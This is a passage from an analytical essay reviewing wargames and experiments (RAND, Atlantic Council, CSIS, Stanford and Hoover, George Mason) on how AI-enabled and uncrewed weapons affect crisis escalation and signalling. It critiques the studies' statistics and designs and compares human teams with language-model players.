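RAND's researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. People have a chance to stop and think, and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate. The most dangerous combination is machines making the decisions and people doing the fighting, because a machine can make a bad decision quickly and people die as a result. But according to Fukuda, the safer combination left the United States and Japan reacting to events while China decided when to escalate.

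The course of the game only partly supports this ranking. China fired the first shots, but the Americans and Japanese, who had people in charge, were the first to kill, responding to the loss of an uncrewed cargo ship and some uncrewed aircraft by killing a submarine crew. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams had refused to retaliate this way, partly because they feared causing casualties. But those teams had lost one old drone to a distant country, while Japan was under blockade. China's mix of crewed and uncrewed forces also mattered, because a policy of answering each loss in kind avoids deaths only if both sides have taken their crews off.

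### Speed, absent crews and weak signals

One of the insights RAND lists from the game is that the speed of autonomous systems can cause inadvertent escalation. But speed seems to play little part in the sequence Fukuda describes, in which the main steps are a blockade, a submarine campaign and a deliberate decision to sink a submarine. Fukuda puts more weight on the Americans' inability to understand what China's AI was trying to do, and on the fact that both sides found it psychologically easier to attack something without a crew.

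The one-destroyer blockade illustrates the first cause. A small blockade could have been a limited warning, a test or a mistake, and the American players couldn't tell which. When a human commander does something odd, the other side can at least ask what a person in that position might want. The Americans' confusion is decent evidence of how people react to a move they can't explain. It is poor evidence of what a real military AI would recommend, because somebody in the game presumably had to invent the AI's advice.

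Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) makes a theoretical argument that leaders who expect an attack at machine speed have a reason to strike first. Once fighting starts, it may move too fast for governments to exchange signals or look for a way out. Machines may also misread signals. A commander may ease off to allow time for talks, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opening could treat the lull as a chance to advance. It could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

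Laird's example is a war in the Baltics around 2030. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may think that NATO is trying to disarm it and may use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Russian leaders could misjudge NATO's aim even if no machine misread anything and they knew exactly what the swarms were destroying.

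Players in the RAND game also used autonomy as a signal, changing the settings on their weapons to show resolve and commitment. The warships near the Senkakus are the clearest case, but we can learn little from China's failure to respond, because China may have been deterred, been unimpressed, or thought the exercise wasn't worth disrupting. Even if a real Chinese commander could tell how the missile defences were set, the commander could infer little about whether the other side would start a fight, because a ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles threatens only someone who was going to fire at it.

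RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if allies and rivals judge American forces by different things. Japan might be reassured by the number of American ships nearby, while China might care how many Americans would die if it attacked them. In that case, replacing crews with machines could keep Japan reassured while doing less to deter China.

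### Underwater drones off Taiwan

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) reports on a two-day game from November 2025 that tested long-range underwater drones in a crisis over Taiwan. AI controlled the drones, which had little contact with their operators while submerged. An American team and a Chinese team played three turns, and a control team decided the outcomes.

The American team began by sending large numbers of drones and other surveillance systems towards Taiwan to show resolve, but China's plans didn't change. The team's leader concluded that the drones were much better for quietly getting into position than for signalling, because hardly anyone could see them. A drone that surfaced to be noticed would lose its main protection.

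As the conflict grew, the Chinese team destroyed drones with little concern about escalation. The control team ruled that China could destroy drones in the Taiwan Strait faster than the United States could replace them. The American team didn't want to risk its few attack submarines at the northern end of the strait, so it relied mainly on drones there. A rival that noticed this could have drawn conclusions about how much the United States would risk in that area.

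The game became much more violent after a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. The frigate then exploded and sank, apparently because a torpedo or an underwater drone had hit it. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved and, without waiting for proof, declared a full blockade and struck bases in Taiwan. The organisers had considered the drones' unclear origin an advantage because it could limit escalation. The Chinese team treated destroying American drones as a minor matter, but it treated an attack that might have come from one as an act of war. Lin-Greenberg's findings concern governments that have lost a drone, so they don't show that a government would hold back if it thought a drone had sunk its ship.

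A former US defence intelligence analyst led the Chinese team, so the team's calm about destroying drones may reflect how Americans expect Beijing to behave. Albacore, which develops underwater drones, helped pay for the game and gave technical advice. Its involvement is a reason to be wary of the brief's call for Congress to move ahead with such drones, but it makes the unflattering findings about signalling and losses somewhat more believable. The game also did not address who would authorise an individual attack by a drone that was out of contact.

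### Whether cheap losses restrain leaders or invite attacks

This evidence may mean that drones give leaders a way to stop escalating. A government that loses a drone can complain and carry on, or even pretend that nothing happened. In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg gives the example of the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a planned summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because neither government would have wanted to talk about it.

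The other reading is that governments will send more drones and shoot down more of them because they expect no serious consequences. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this too. In *Game of Drones* (2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, he says that drones may encourage states to enter their rivals' airspace more often, and that shooting at a drone is a less risky way to object. The 2022 paper adds that another of his wargames showed leaders to be more willing to shoot down drones. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he claims that operations with drones are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed forces. This claim is about each operation and leaves open what happens when there are many more of them.

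Suppose an incident with a crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of starting a wider fight and a drone incident has a 1% chance. Two crewed incidents a year would give a total risk of about 10%, and so would ten drone incidents. Twenty drone incidents would raise the risk to about 18%, even though each is much safer than a crewed one. These numbers are invented, and none of the games measured the real ones, but they show how both readings can be correct. The total risk depends on how much more often governments act when nobody is on board.

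The sum also depends on the tenth loss being no more provocative than the first. Lin-Greenberg doubts this, because repeated losses could leave a military unable to do its job, and a country with few drones would reach that point sooner. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan responded to the sinking of an uncrewed cargo ship by sending forces to hunt submarines, and killed people only after they had lost aircraft as well. A rival that has gone unpunished for several losses may assume it can safely inflict another, just as the owner is running out of patience.

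Recent events in Europe fit both readings. In 2025 Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. NATO governments were evidently more willing to fire when no pilot would die, and Russia did not respond with a major attack. But Russia also sent a lot of drones. The comparison with the jets is imperfect, since a government may shoot at a drone not only because doing so seems low-risk, but also because it can't tell where the drone will crash or what it is carrying.

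The evidence that losing a single drone leads to restraint is fairly strong, since a randomised game, a survey and several real incidents all point the same way. The case that drones make a whole crisis safer is much weaker, because it depends on both governments having roughly the same idea of how many losses are tolerable, and on neither mistaking an attack on something valuable for an attack on a mere machine. China's players may have thought that an empty cargo ship was a low-risk target, but for Japan it was part of the trade that the blockade was meant to stop.

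## The CSIS experiment on not knowing a rival's AI

The American players in RAND's game could not work out what China's AI was trying to do, but a single game can't show whether this changed their decisions. In early 2023, CSIS researchers tested whether national security professionals handle a crisis differently when they don't know how a nuclear rival uses AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, reports no significant difference on almost every measure. The exception was in the last round, when the players who knew less hit back harder. The experiment had only 29 players, too few to be very confident in either result.

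### Three rounds as Green State

The players each had at least ten years' experience in national security and acted for Green State. Green's treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons, and either could retaliate after a nuclear attack. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and sent them to separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, which were to deter Purple and limit the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned that Purple's AI roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple had built it into its decision-making.

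This was a 1.5-sided game. The players didn't know that Purple was following a script, and Purple escalated whatever they did:

1. A crisis began over Orange. Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. CSIS ranked the six from 1 (mildest) to 6 (harshest).
2. Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, and the attack killed up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green. Purple threatened broader attacks if either country responded. Players chose a military response from a menu of 24 and the part of Purple's battle network that it should affect.
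3. Purple attacked across the region, hitting Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports. Green lost 10% of its air and naval forces. Purple said that further strikes by Green might force it to use nuclear weapons. Players again chose a response and a target.

A battle network is the systems a military uses to find and attack targets. CSIS divided it into five layers: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and effectors, which are mostly weapons. In the second and third rounds, players also rated the escalation their response might cause on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

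### What the two groups chose

| Measure | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: responses at level 1 | 10 | 4 | No, across all six levels |
| Round 1: responses at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No, across all six levels |
| Rounds 2 and 3: preferred target | Decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Rounds 2 and 3: expected escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
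| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

In the first round, over 60% of players in each group combined several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and military pressure. CSIS concludes that AI will add to strategy without fundamentally changing it. But the menu explains much of this result, because a player picking three of the 24 options at random would combine at least two instruments 96% of the time. CSIS also writes that no player relied on a single instrument. If so, all of them combined at least two, and the 60% may count only those who used three. Random picks would do that 43% of the time, so players may have had some real preference for variety.

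According to CSIS, players who knew about Purple's AI chose weaker responses because they expected it to detect weak signals, so a small diplomatic or intelligence move seemed enough. The other group used medium-strength responses to probe Purple's abilities and resolve. If that explanation is right, a sender who doesn't know how well its rival can read signals will send a stronger one, and the rival may take the extra force as hostility.

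The evidence for this is thin. If every choice were independent and there were no real difference between the groups, a gap as large as the one at level 3 would arise just under 5% of the time, which barely meets the usual standard for significance. But each player made three choices, and CSIS singled out two of the six levels. The percentages also imply about 39 choices per group, or 13 players, so a few players' choices seem to be missing.

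Once fighting began, players who knew about Purple's AI talked about attacking the decision-making layer, for example by feeding false data to the software that advised Purple's leaders. They hoped to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were warier of hitting data centres, which often share sites with energy and telecommunications facilities, because Purple might see this as an attack on civilians. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons, since that would weaken Purple's ability to retaliate regardless of how its software worked. They favoured a physical strike over a cyberattack partly because a strike would be a visible signal. Some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information.

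The only significant difference between the two groups came in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and said they were signalling to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms, hoping to preserve a way out. The other group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a conventional blow hard enough to make Purple stop. Yet the two groups' ratings of the escalation risk did not differ significantly, so the players who hit harder apparently didn't think they were taking a much bigger risk. The game ended before anyone could find out how Purple would have seen the harder blow.

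### Surveillance flights and automated warning

Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region in the first round. Green saw this as a cautious step that would give earlier warning of an attack. But players who knew about Purple's AI realised that an automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct messages to Purple's leaders to reduce the danger. They also thought the software would estimate the probability of war and be unlikely to treat a few extra flights as proof of an attack.

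CSIS supports them with an argument about base rates. Surveillance is common and war is rare, so a system trained on past deployments should seldom predict war from extra flights alone. That is reasonable, but a warning system's designers also choose how high the estimated chance of war must be to trigger an alarm, and they may set that threshold low because missing a real attack would be disastrous. Suppose the system normally estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of war after extra flights and sounds an alarm at 1 in 200. Jamming and ship movements that raised that estimate fivefold would trigger the alarm.

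The group that didn't know about Purple's AI had a harder problem. It wanted to use surveillance to find out whether Purple had AI that might misread Green's intentions, but such an AI might misread the surveillance too. Some players also expected Purple to respond by deploying its own forces so it wouldn't seem to be falling behind. The group decided the information was worth the risk. It combined the surveillance with third-party mediation and moved ships and aircraft away from Purple to show that it wanted to calm the crisis.

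Purple would therefore have seen more sensors and fewer weapons nearby. A human analyst might find this reassuring, but software that gave more weight to surveillance than to withdrawals might not. The experiment couldn't test either possibility because Purple's next attack was already in the script.

### How large a difference 29 players could reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. For a comparison of two percentages, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula that under those conventions becomes:

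n per group = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of each group that would make a particular choice. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a smaller gap between the shares requires a much larger study, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Suppose that 50% of players would recommend a military response if they knew about Purple's AI and 75% would if they didn't. Any government would want to know about a shift that large, but an experiment would need about 55 players per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it (7.84 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625). CSIS had 14 or 15 per group, which gave it only about a 30% chance. For an 80% chance with groups that small, the share would have had to rise from 50% to about 92%, or from seven players to 13 in a group of 14. For ratings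 such as the escalation scale, the groups' averages would have had to differ by about one standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

An earlier cyber study with a similar Green–Purple scenario gives an idea of a realistic effect size. In Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, 57 of 100 respondents wanted to de-escalate in one condition and 28 of 100 in another. Even a difference that large would take 42 people per group to detect reliably.

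CSIS nevertheless writes that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how players managed the crisis. Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect is a very common mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake. CSIS's own account of the discussions suggests that there was an effect, because it describes uncertainty about Purple's AI as having a significant impact on the second group's decision-making and leading it to seek more diplomatic contact.

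*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods, for showing that an effect is negligible. Researchers decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The CSIS experiment had only 29 players, so its data rule out very little. Even if exactly half of each group had chosen the same response, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would have been ±36 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 190 players per group.

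The null results count against the idea that not knowing about a rival's AI makes almost everyone choose force at the start of a crisis, because an effect that strong would probably have shown up. But the results can't support CSIS's broader claim that they contradict people who see AI as inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment didn't test how players respond to a rival without it. The researchers acknowledge that they need more players, including more from outside the United States, and conditions in which the rival has either no AI or better AI than Green.

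### Players who talk to each other

The formula assumes that each player's choice is independent. CSIS's players chose individually but discussed the crisis with others in their room. A persuasive former general could sway a whole room, and the analysis would then count one person's opinion several times. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients treated as a group may have similar results even though researchers assigned each of them at random.

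Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in a group and ICC measures how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. If each condition had two rooms of seven players and the ICC were 0.2 (an invented figure), the design effect would be 2.2, and the fourteen players in each condition would provide about as much information as six independent ones.

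CSIS ran two exercises, so each condition had at most two rooms, and perhaps only one. With one room per condition, nobody can separate the effect of the intelligence estimate from the effect of the room. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) made this objection to a Thai trial that compared one hospital with another, in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*. Two rooms per condition would be only slightly better, because four rooms can be split evenly between two conditions in just six ways. If the rooms are the units of comparison, even the most lopsided result would arise by chance one time in three.

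This matters most for the third round. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI may have responded more forcefully for that reason, or because somebody in the room made a good case for escalating to de-escalate. CSIS also reports at least six statistical comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one came out significant. Naqvi and colleagues also point out that when a small study finds a real effect, it is likely to exaggerate its size. The result justifies running a larger experiment, but it is weak support for CSIS's advice that governments make rivals' use of AI a priority for their intelligence agencies, even if that advice is sensible on other grounds.

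### The case for a scripted rival

With so few players, the script was a reasonable choice. If people had played Purple, a bold team in one room and a timid team in the other would have produced two different crises after the first round, and any difference between the Green groups could have come from their opponents. The script also meant that all 29 players could play Green, and it put them in a situation they might otherwise have avoided. The organisers of the 1961 Berlin games had struggled to provoke senior officials into escalating at all, but every CSIS player had to respond to an attack on early-warning radars.

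Because Purple's moves were scripted, Green's signals had no effect on them. Players who chose restraint in the first round saw Purple attack anyway, and those who chose it again in the second saw a much larger attack. This can't by itself explain why the two groups differed, because Purple treated both the same way. But it may have taught players in both groups that restraint was useless, so the third round is a poor guide to how often real officials would choose force. According to Reddie (2024), wargames capture strategic interaction and surveys don't, but a fixed script removes most of that interaction.

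CSIS had used live opponents a year earlier. *The Coming Storm* describes three simulations of the war in Ukraine in March 2022, in which more than 60 players represented NATO or Russia and had imperfect information about the other side's intentions. A rival played by people can misunderstand a signal, but organisers need many more games to separate the effect of a treatment from that of a particular opponent.

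An AI opponent, such as CSIS's Red Kraken, is a newer compromise. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), NATO players faced an AI opponent over five turns after a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. NSI deliberately gave both the players and the AI incomplete information and recorded what each produced. An AI opponent can respond to a surveillance flight and can misread it, though not necessarily as a Russian commander would.

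## The Stanford game about an AI weapon that misfires

In a game from Stanford University, players set the rules for an AI weapon and then learn that it has killed people on the other side. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compares the choices that 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, made in the game with those of three language models. The scenario is close to the problem raised by the drone-boat exercise, because the rival has no direct way to tell whether anyone meant to kill its citizens. But nobody plays the rival, so the game measures how one side behaves after a misfire and not what the other side would believe.

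### A carrier group near Taiwan

The scenario takes place in 2026. The United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, China rehearses an invasion, and an American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait. Chinese warships, coast guard vessels and maritime militia (fishing boats that work for the state) follow the group, and the militia boats come dangerously close. Militia crews fire light weapons at a helicopter taking security staff to a destroyer with mechanical trouble. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

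Each team plays a committee of deputy cabinet officials that advises the president. The commander has asked to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group, tells friend from foe and ranks targets. The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

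The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, makes a strong case for the system. Crews are overworked, the existing defences react too slowly, and commanders are struggling to interpret the rules on when they may fire. According to the briefing, the system is also 25–30% more effective when it fires without waiting for a person. Teams therefore know how much effectiveness they give up by keeping a person in the loop, but the Chinese government in the scenario never sees that figure.

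In move one, teams can give any combination of seven orders. Three concern the AI's role: it can choose targets and fire, it can choose targets while a person fires, or people can do both. The other four range from holding fire no matter what to firing at any Chinese vessel that comes close. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the system's accuracy and its crew's training. In tests, the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and the crew had either basic training or extensive practice in conditions much like the crisis.

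Move two begins three days later, after hundreds of incidents. A destroyer in the AI network opens fire on nearby militia boats and causes significant casualties. People in China hail the dead fishermen as heroes and demand punishment, while America's allies wait to see how it responds. The shooting happens whatever the team recommended, even if it wanted people to make every decision. Lamparth and colleagues write that they told every team the weapon had not performed as intended, but they don't specify in the printed script whether the software or an officer decided to shoot.

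Each team then faces one of two versions of China's reaction. In the calmer one, China condemns the United States and announces live-fire exercises, but it calls for calm, and its militia and coast guard boats pull away from the carrier group. In the other, China declares the seas around Taiwan to be its internal waters and moves to control all flights to and from the island. American intelligence also reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification. The team writes a response plan and chooses from 14 actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an attack.

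### What the 48 teams did

China's behaviour affected the teams' choices. Lamparth and colleagues detected no effect of the system's accuracy or the crew's training.

The result for accuracy is less surprising if a committee expects hundreds of encounters. Over 300 incidents, a system with 80% accuracy would get 60 wrong, and one with 97% accuracy would still get nine wrong. Not every mistake would lead to a shot, but players who feared even one wrongful killing had reason to distrust both systems. The briefing also gave a single accuracy figure for two very different mistakes. Missing a real attack endangers American sailors, while mistaking a fishing boat for an attacker endangers the boat's crew.

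The experiment could also have missed a real effect. It had about 24 teams at each level of accuracy. If half the teams with the worse system gave some order, about 85% of the teams with the better system would have had to give it for the study to detect the difference reliably. An earlier draft of the paper, based on 107 participants in 21 teams, reported that accuracy tended to matter but warned that the data were limited. The full sample did not confirm this, which is a good reason for caution about CSIS's one significant result. The Stanford design also avoids CSIS's problem with players who influence each other, because it compares whole teams.

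The effect of China's behaviour is easier to believe but harder to interpret. The two versions of China differ in their words, actions and secret intentions at once, so nobody can tell whether the teams were responding to the boats' withdrawal, the call for calm or the intelligence about Xi's speech. Real officials seldom get such a clear report of what a rival intends. The result shows that American players treat a hostile China differently from a cautious one when the organisers tell them which they face, but not whether they could have told the two apart by themselves.

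Lamparth and colleagues present the teams' firing rules in charts and discuss them mainly by comparison with language models. People chose fully automatic fire less often than GPT-3.5 did, and they chose AI targeting with a human trigger less often than GPT-4 did. They also chose "hold fire unless fired upon" less often than either model. People may have been bolder, or they may have preferred a stricter order, such as waiting for the president's approval.

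### The comparison with language models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each received the human players' materials and simulated whole teams, writing out a discussion and then stating the team's decisions. Newer OpenAI models have long since replaced all three, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

| Players | Actions that matched people's (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a restrained move one |
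|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

An action "matched" if the model and the human teams did not differ significantly in how often they chose it, so some matches may hide differences that the study was too small to detect. But the draft had reported only 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and eight for GPT-4. Larger samples usually reveal more differences, so the higher counts in the full sample are mildly reassuring, unless the analysis also changed.

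The count gives every action equal weight, which makes GPT-3.5 look better than it should. It matched people most often, but it ordered ships to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to its instructions, it gave that order 17 percentage points more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. A model is a poor substitute for people if it agrees with them about gathering intelligence but not about opening fire.

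The aggression figures also need careful reading, because the researchers call their classification of actions subjective and use it only to compare players. They classed 12 of the 14 actions in move two as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, and even leaving both targeting and firing to people counted as aggressive in move one. The comparison shows that a restrained start made people less likely to be aggressive later, and that of the three models, GPT-4 came closest to this pattern.

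The simulated discussions were unlike real ones. Each character usually made only one short statement, and almost nobody disagreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players must argue their way to an agreement didn't help. The human players argued more than the models' characters, even though the Hoover briefing had told them to cooperate and to leave out rivalry between the services. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices.

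The researchers also described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, and then every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. This is a serious failing in simulated players, because a wargame depends on different people seeing the same event differently. The finding covers only three models.

### George Mason's version, with a live opponent

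In December 2023, NSI at George Mason University adapted the Stanford scenario and had people play China. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two American committees, one of nine people and one simulated by GPT-4, that faced the crisis separately over three turns. The crisis began with a stranded destroyer and grew into a blockade, and it involved no misfiring weapon.

The human committee authorised lethal force to reach the destroyer if milder measures failed. Later it ordered warships to escort merchant vessels and told China that an attack on an American satellite would be an act of war. GPT-4's responses favoured talks, better cyber defences and narrow sanctions. China backed down against the human committee but invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, when it faced GPT-4. China's players chose to invade because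 they saw little American commitment to defending Taiwan.

The human committee had decided not to fight for those islands. It warned China that taking them would be a significant escalation, avoided saying that the United States would defend them, and promised force only if China attacked Taiwan's main island. So China gave up the islands partly because of a warning with no military plan behind it. In Fearon's model, leaders who send costly signals never bluff, but this warning was partly a bluff and seems to have worked.

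One game is limited evidence. In this one, American NSI staff played China, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the organisers had not fully separated them from the human committee's discussions. The staff may therefore have responded to the people they had been talking to as much as to those people's signals. GPT-4's caution is also hard to generalise from, because at Stanford it had been more willing than people to escalate in move one. The organisers' instructions may explain such reversals. In War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, models playing two nuclear rivals avoided war until the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

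Still, the China team's reading of GPT-4 suggests that if a government has just killed someone by mistake and tries to calm things down, its rival may see those steps as a lack of resolve.

### The same misfire from the Chinese side

Hoover has kept running the game. At a session in Washington in autumn 2025, the participants played senior Chinese generals advising Xi. They were political staffers and China specialists, along with the journalist Joshua Keating, who described the session for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). The players had to decide whether to turn on an AI system that coordinated the defences of China's ships and had reached 95% accuracy in tests.

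Keating's group turned the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every group in the game kept human approval, however bad the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed US service members. American politicians demanded revenge, the US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

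In a later interview, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating said that players seemed to regard automation as escalatory in itself. A former head of US nuclear forces had also told him that if North Korea automated its nuclear launches, he would recommend a much more aggressive American posture. These are one journalist's impressions, and the players were guessing how Chinese generals think. But they are consistent with the British survey, in which an automated nuclear threat made the public more supportive of military spending. They also suggest that choosing to require human approval could be a meaningful signal if the rival could see it.

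After the malfunction, that signal would make it harder for the government to claim an accident. If it has announced that a person approves every shot, its rival can reasonably conclude that a person approved this one. The government can reply that the software ignored the setting, which makes its promise worthless, or that the officer approved a bad recommendation, which concedes that somebody did decide to fire. A government that had admitted to letting its ships fire automatically could more easily claim an accident, although it would look more reckless.

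Human approval also doesn't help when the person approving has been misinformed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. If they had intercepted it, China would have faced a deliberate act based on a false belief. An inquiry could have shown that the report was wrong, but proving that US officials had believed it would have been much harder.

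### Whether a rival would believe it was an accident

A government in this position could apologise, switch the weapon off or open an inquiry. The game doesn't list these options for move two, though a team could write them into its response plan or include them under diplomacy. The game ends before China can respond, so it has not tested whether any of them works. The best available guides are the theory of costly signals and a few real incidents.

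The effect of a US response depends on how often China thinks a deliberate attacker would respond the same way. Suppose China initially sees a 30% chance that the shooting was an accident. It expects the United States to apologise after 90% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks, since an apology is easy to make. An apology would then raise China's estimate of the chance of an accident only to 39%. If China expects some harder step after 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, that step would raise its estimate to 63%. These numbers are invented, but an exercise could ask players for their own.

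An apology may still rule out the motive of frightening China, because a government with that aim would want China to know it had fired on purpose, and apologising would undermine that message. The government could still have been testing how much it could get away with, since it would then be glad to apologise.

Real apologies have had mixed results. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton apologised, American investigators blamed a targeting error, and the United States paid compensation. China publicly rejected the explanation, but the two countries did not fight. Keating points out that relations were friendlier then and China's military was much smaller. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot died. The United States said it was very sorry for the death without accepting blame, and China released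 the spy plane's crew. An apology can apparently help end a crisis even when the two sides never agree on what happened, perhaps because it gives the injured government something to show its public.

Switching the system off would be a greater sacrifice, because by the briefing's figures, ships that had been firing automatically would lose between a fifth and a quarter of their combat effectiveness. That loss would matter more to a government planning another attack than to one that wanted the crisis to end, so in theory a switch-off would let others tell the two apart. The United States has done something similar before. After the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, according to CNAS (2026). But the pilots this protected were on the same side and had every reason to believe the system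 was off. China could not see the setting on an American ship, and the crew could reverse it in seconds.

China would be able to see the carrier group leave. But it had been demanding a withdrawal before the shooting, so it might take one as proof that pressure works.

The game's players plan for one week, but a serious inquiry into military software could take months. China would discount a report that the US Navy wrote about itself. Joint investigators with access to the system's records would be more convincing, but they would learn how the system picks its targets. A public promise to release the findings by a certain date would make it a little harder for the US government to withhold or delay them.

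Even a completely honest inquiry might not calm China. Investigators could find that nobody intended the shooting, but also that Washington had knowingly switched on a system that misjudged up to 30% of threats. Worse test results would make the accident more believable but the decision to use the weapon harder to forgive. The system's accuracy made no detectable difference to the American teams that set the rules, but it could matter a great deal to China, whose citizens died.

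Some of the persuading has to happen before anything goes wrong. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise that CNAS ran with Hoover about uncrewed American and Chinese fleets in the South China Sea. The experts concluded that the United States should announce safety rules for its uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to adopt any or broke the ones it had accepted. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who convened the exercise, said the United States probably wouldn't give up much by doing so, because it would program its vehicles to behave that way anyway.

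By the logic of costly signals, an announcement that gives little away is weak evidence of American intentions. It could still help China recognise normal behaviour. If American boats have kept a published distance from Chinese vessels for two years and one suddenly rams a trawler, a fault is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a fleet with no known rules. This works only if the boats follow the rules and China has watched them do it. Even then, a rival that already suspects the worst could decide that the Americans had built up a good record to have an excuse.

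Hoover could test some of this with its existing games. Teams playing China could write a message to Washington after their weapon kills Americans, and teams playing the United States could read it and estimate the chance that the killing was an accident. To learn whether Beijing would believe an explanation from Washington, the organisers would need players who know how Chinese officials judge such explanations.

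## Exercises with companies, civil society and foreign experts

American organisers usually ask other Americans to play China or Russia, and they often leave out companies. This makes a game easier to run but excludes the people most likely to disagree about what a sender gives up by sending a signal. A company can refuse a request that a cabinet official would carry out, and a foreign expert may genuinely misread a step that every American in the room understands. CSET called for exercises with allies and competitors partly for this reason. But company and foreign participants also have secrets to protect, and they may say what their employer or government wants the others to hear.

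### Companies as players

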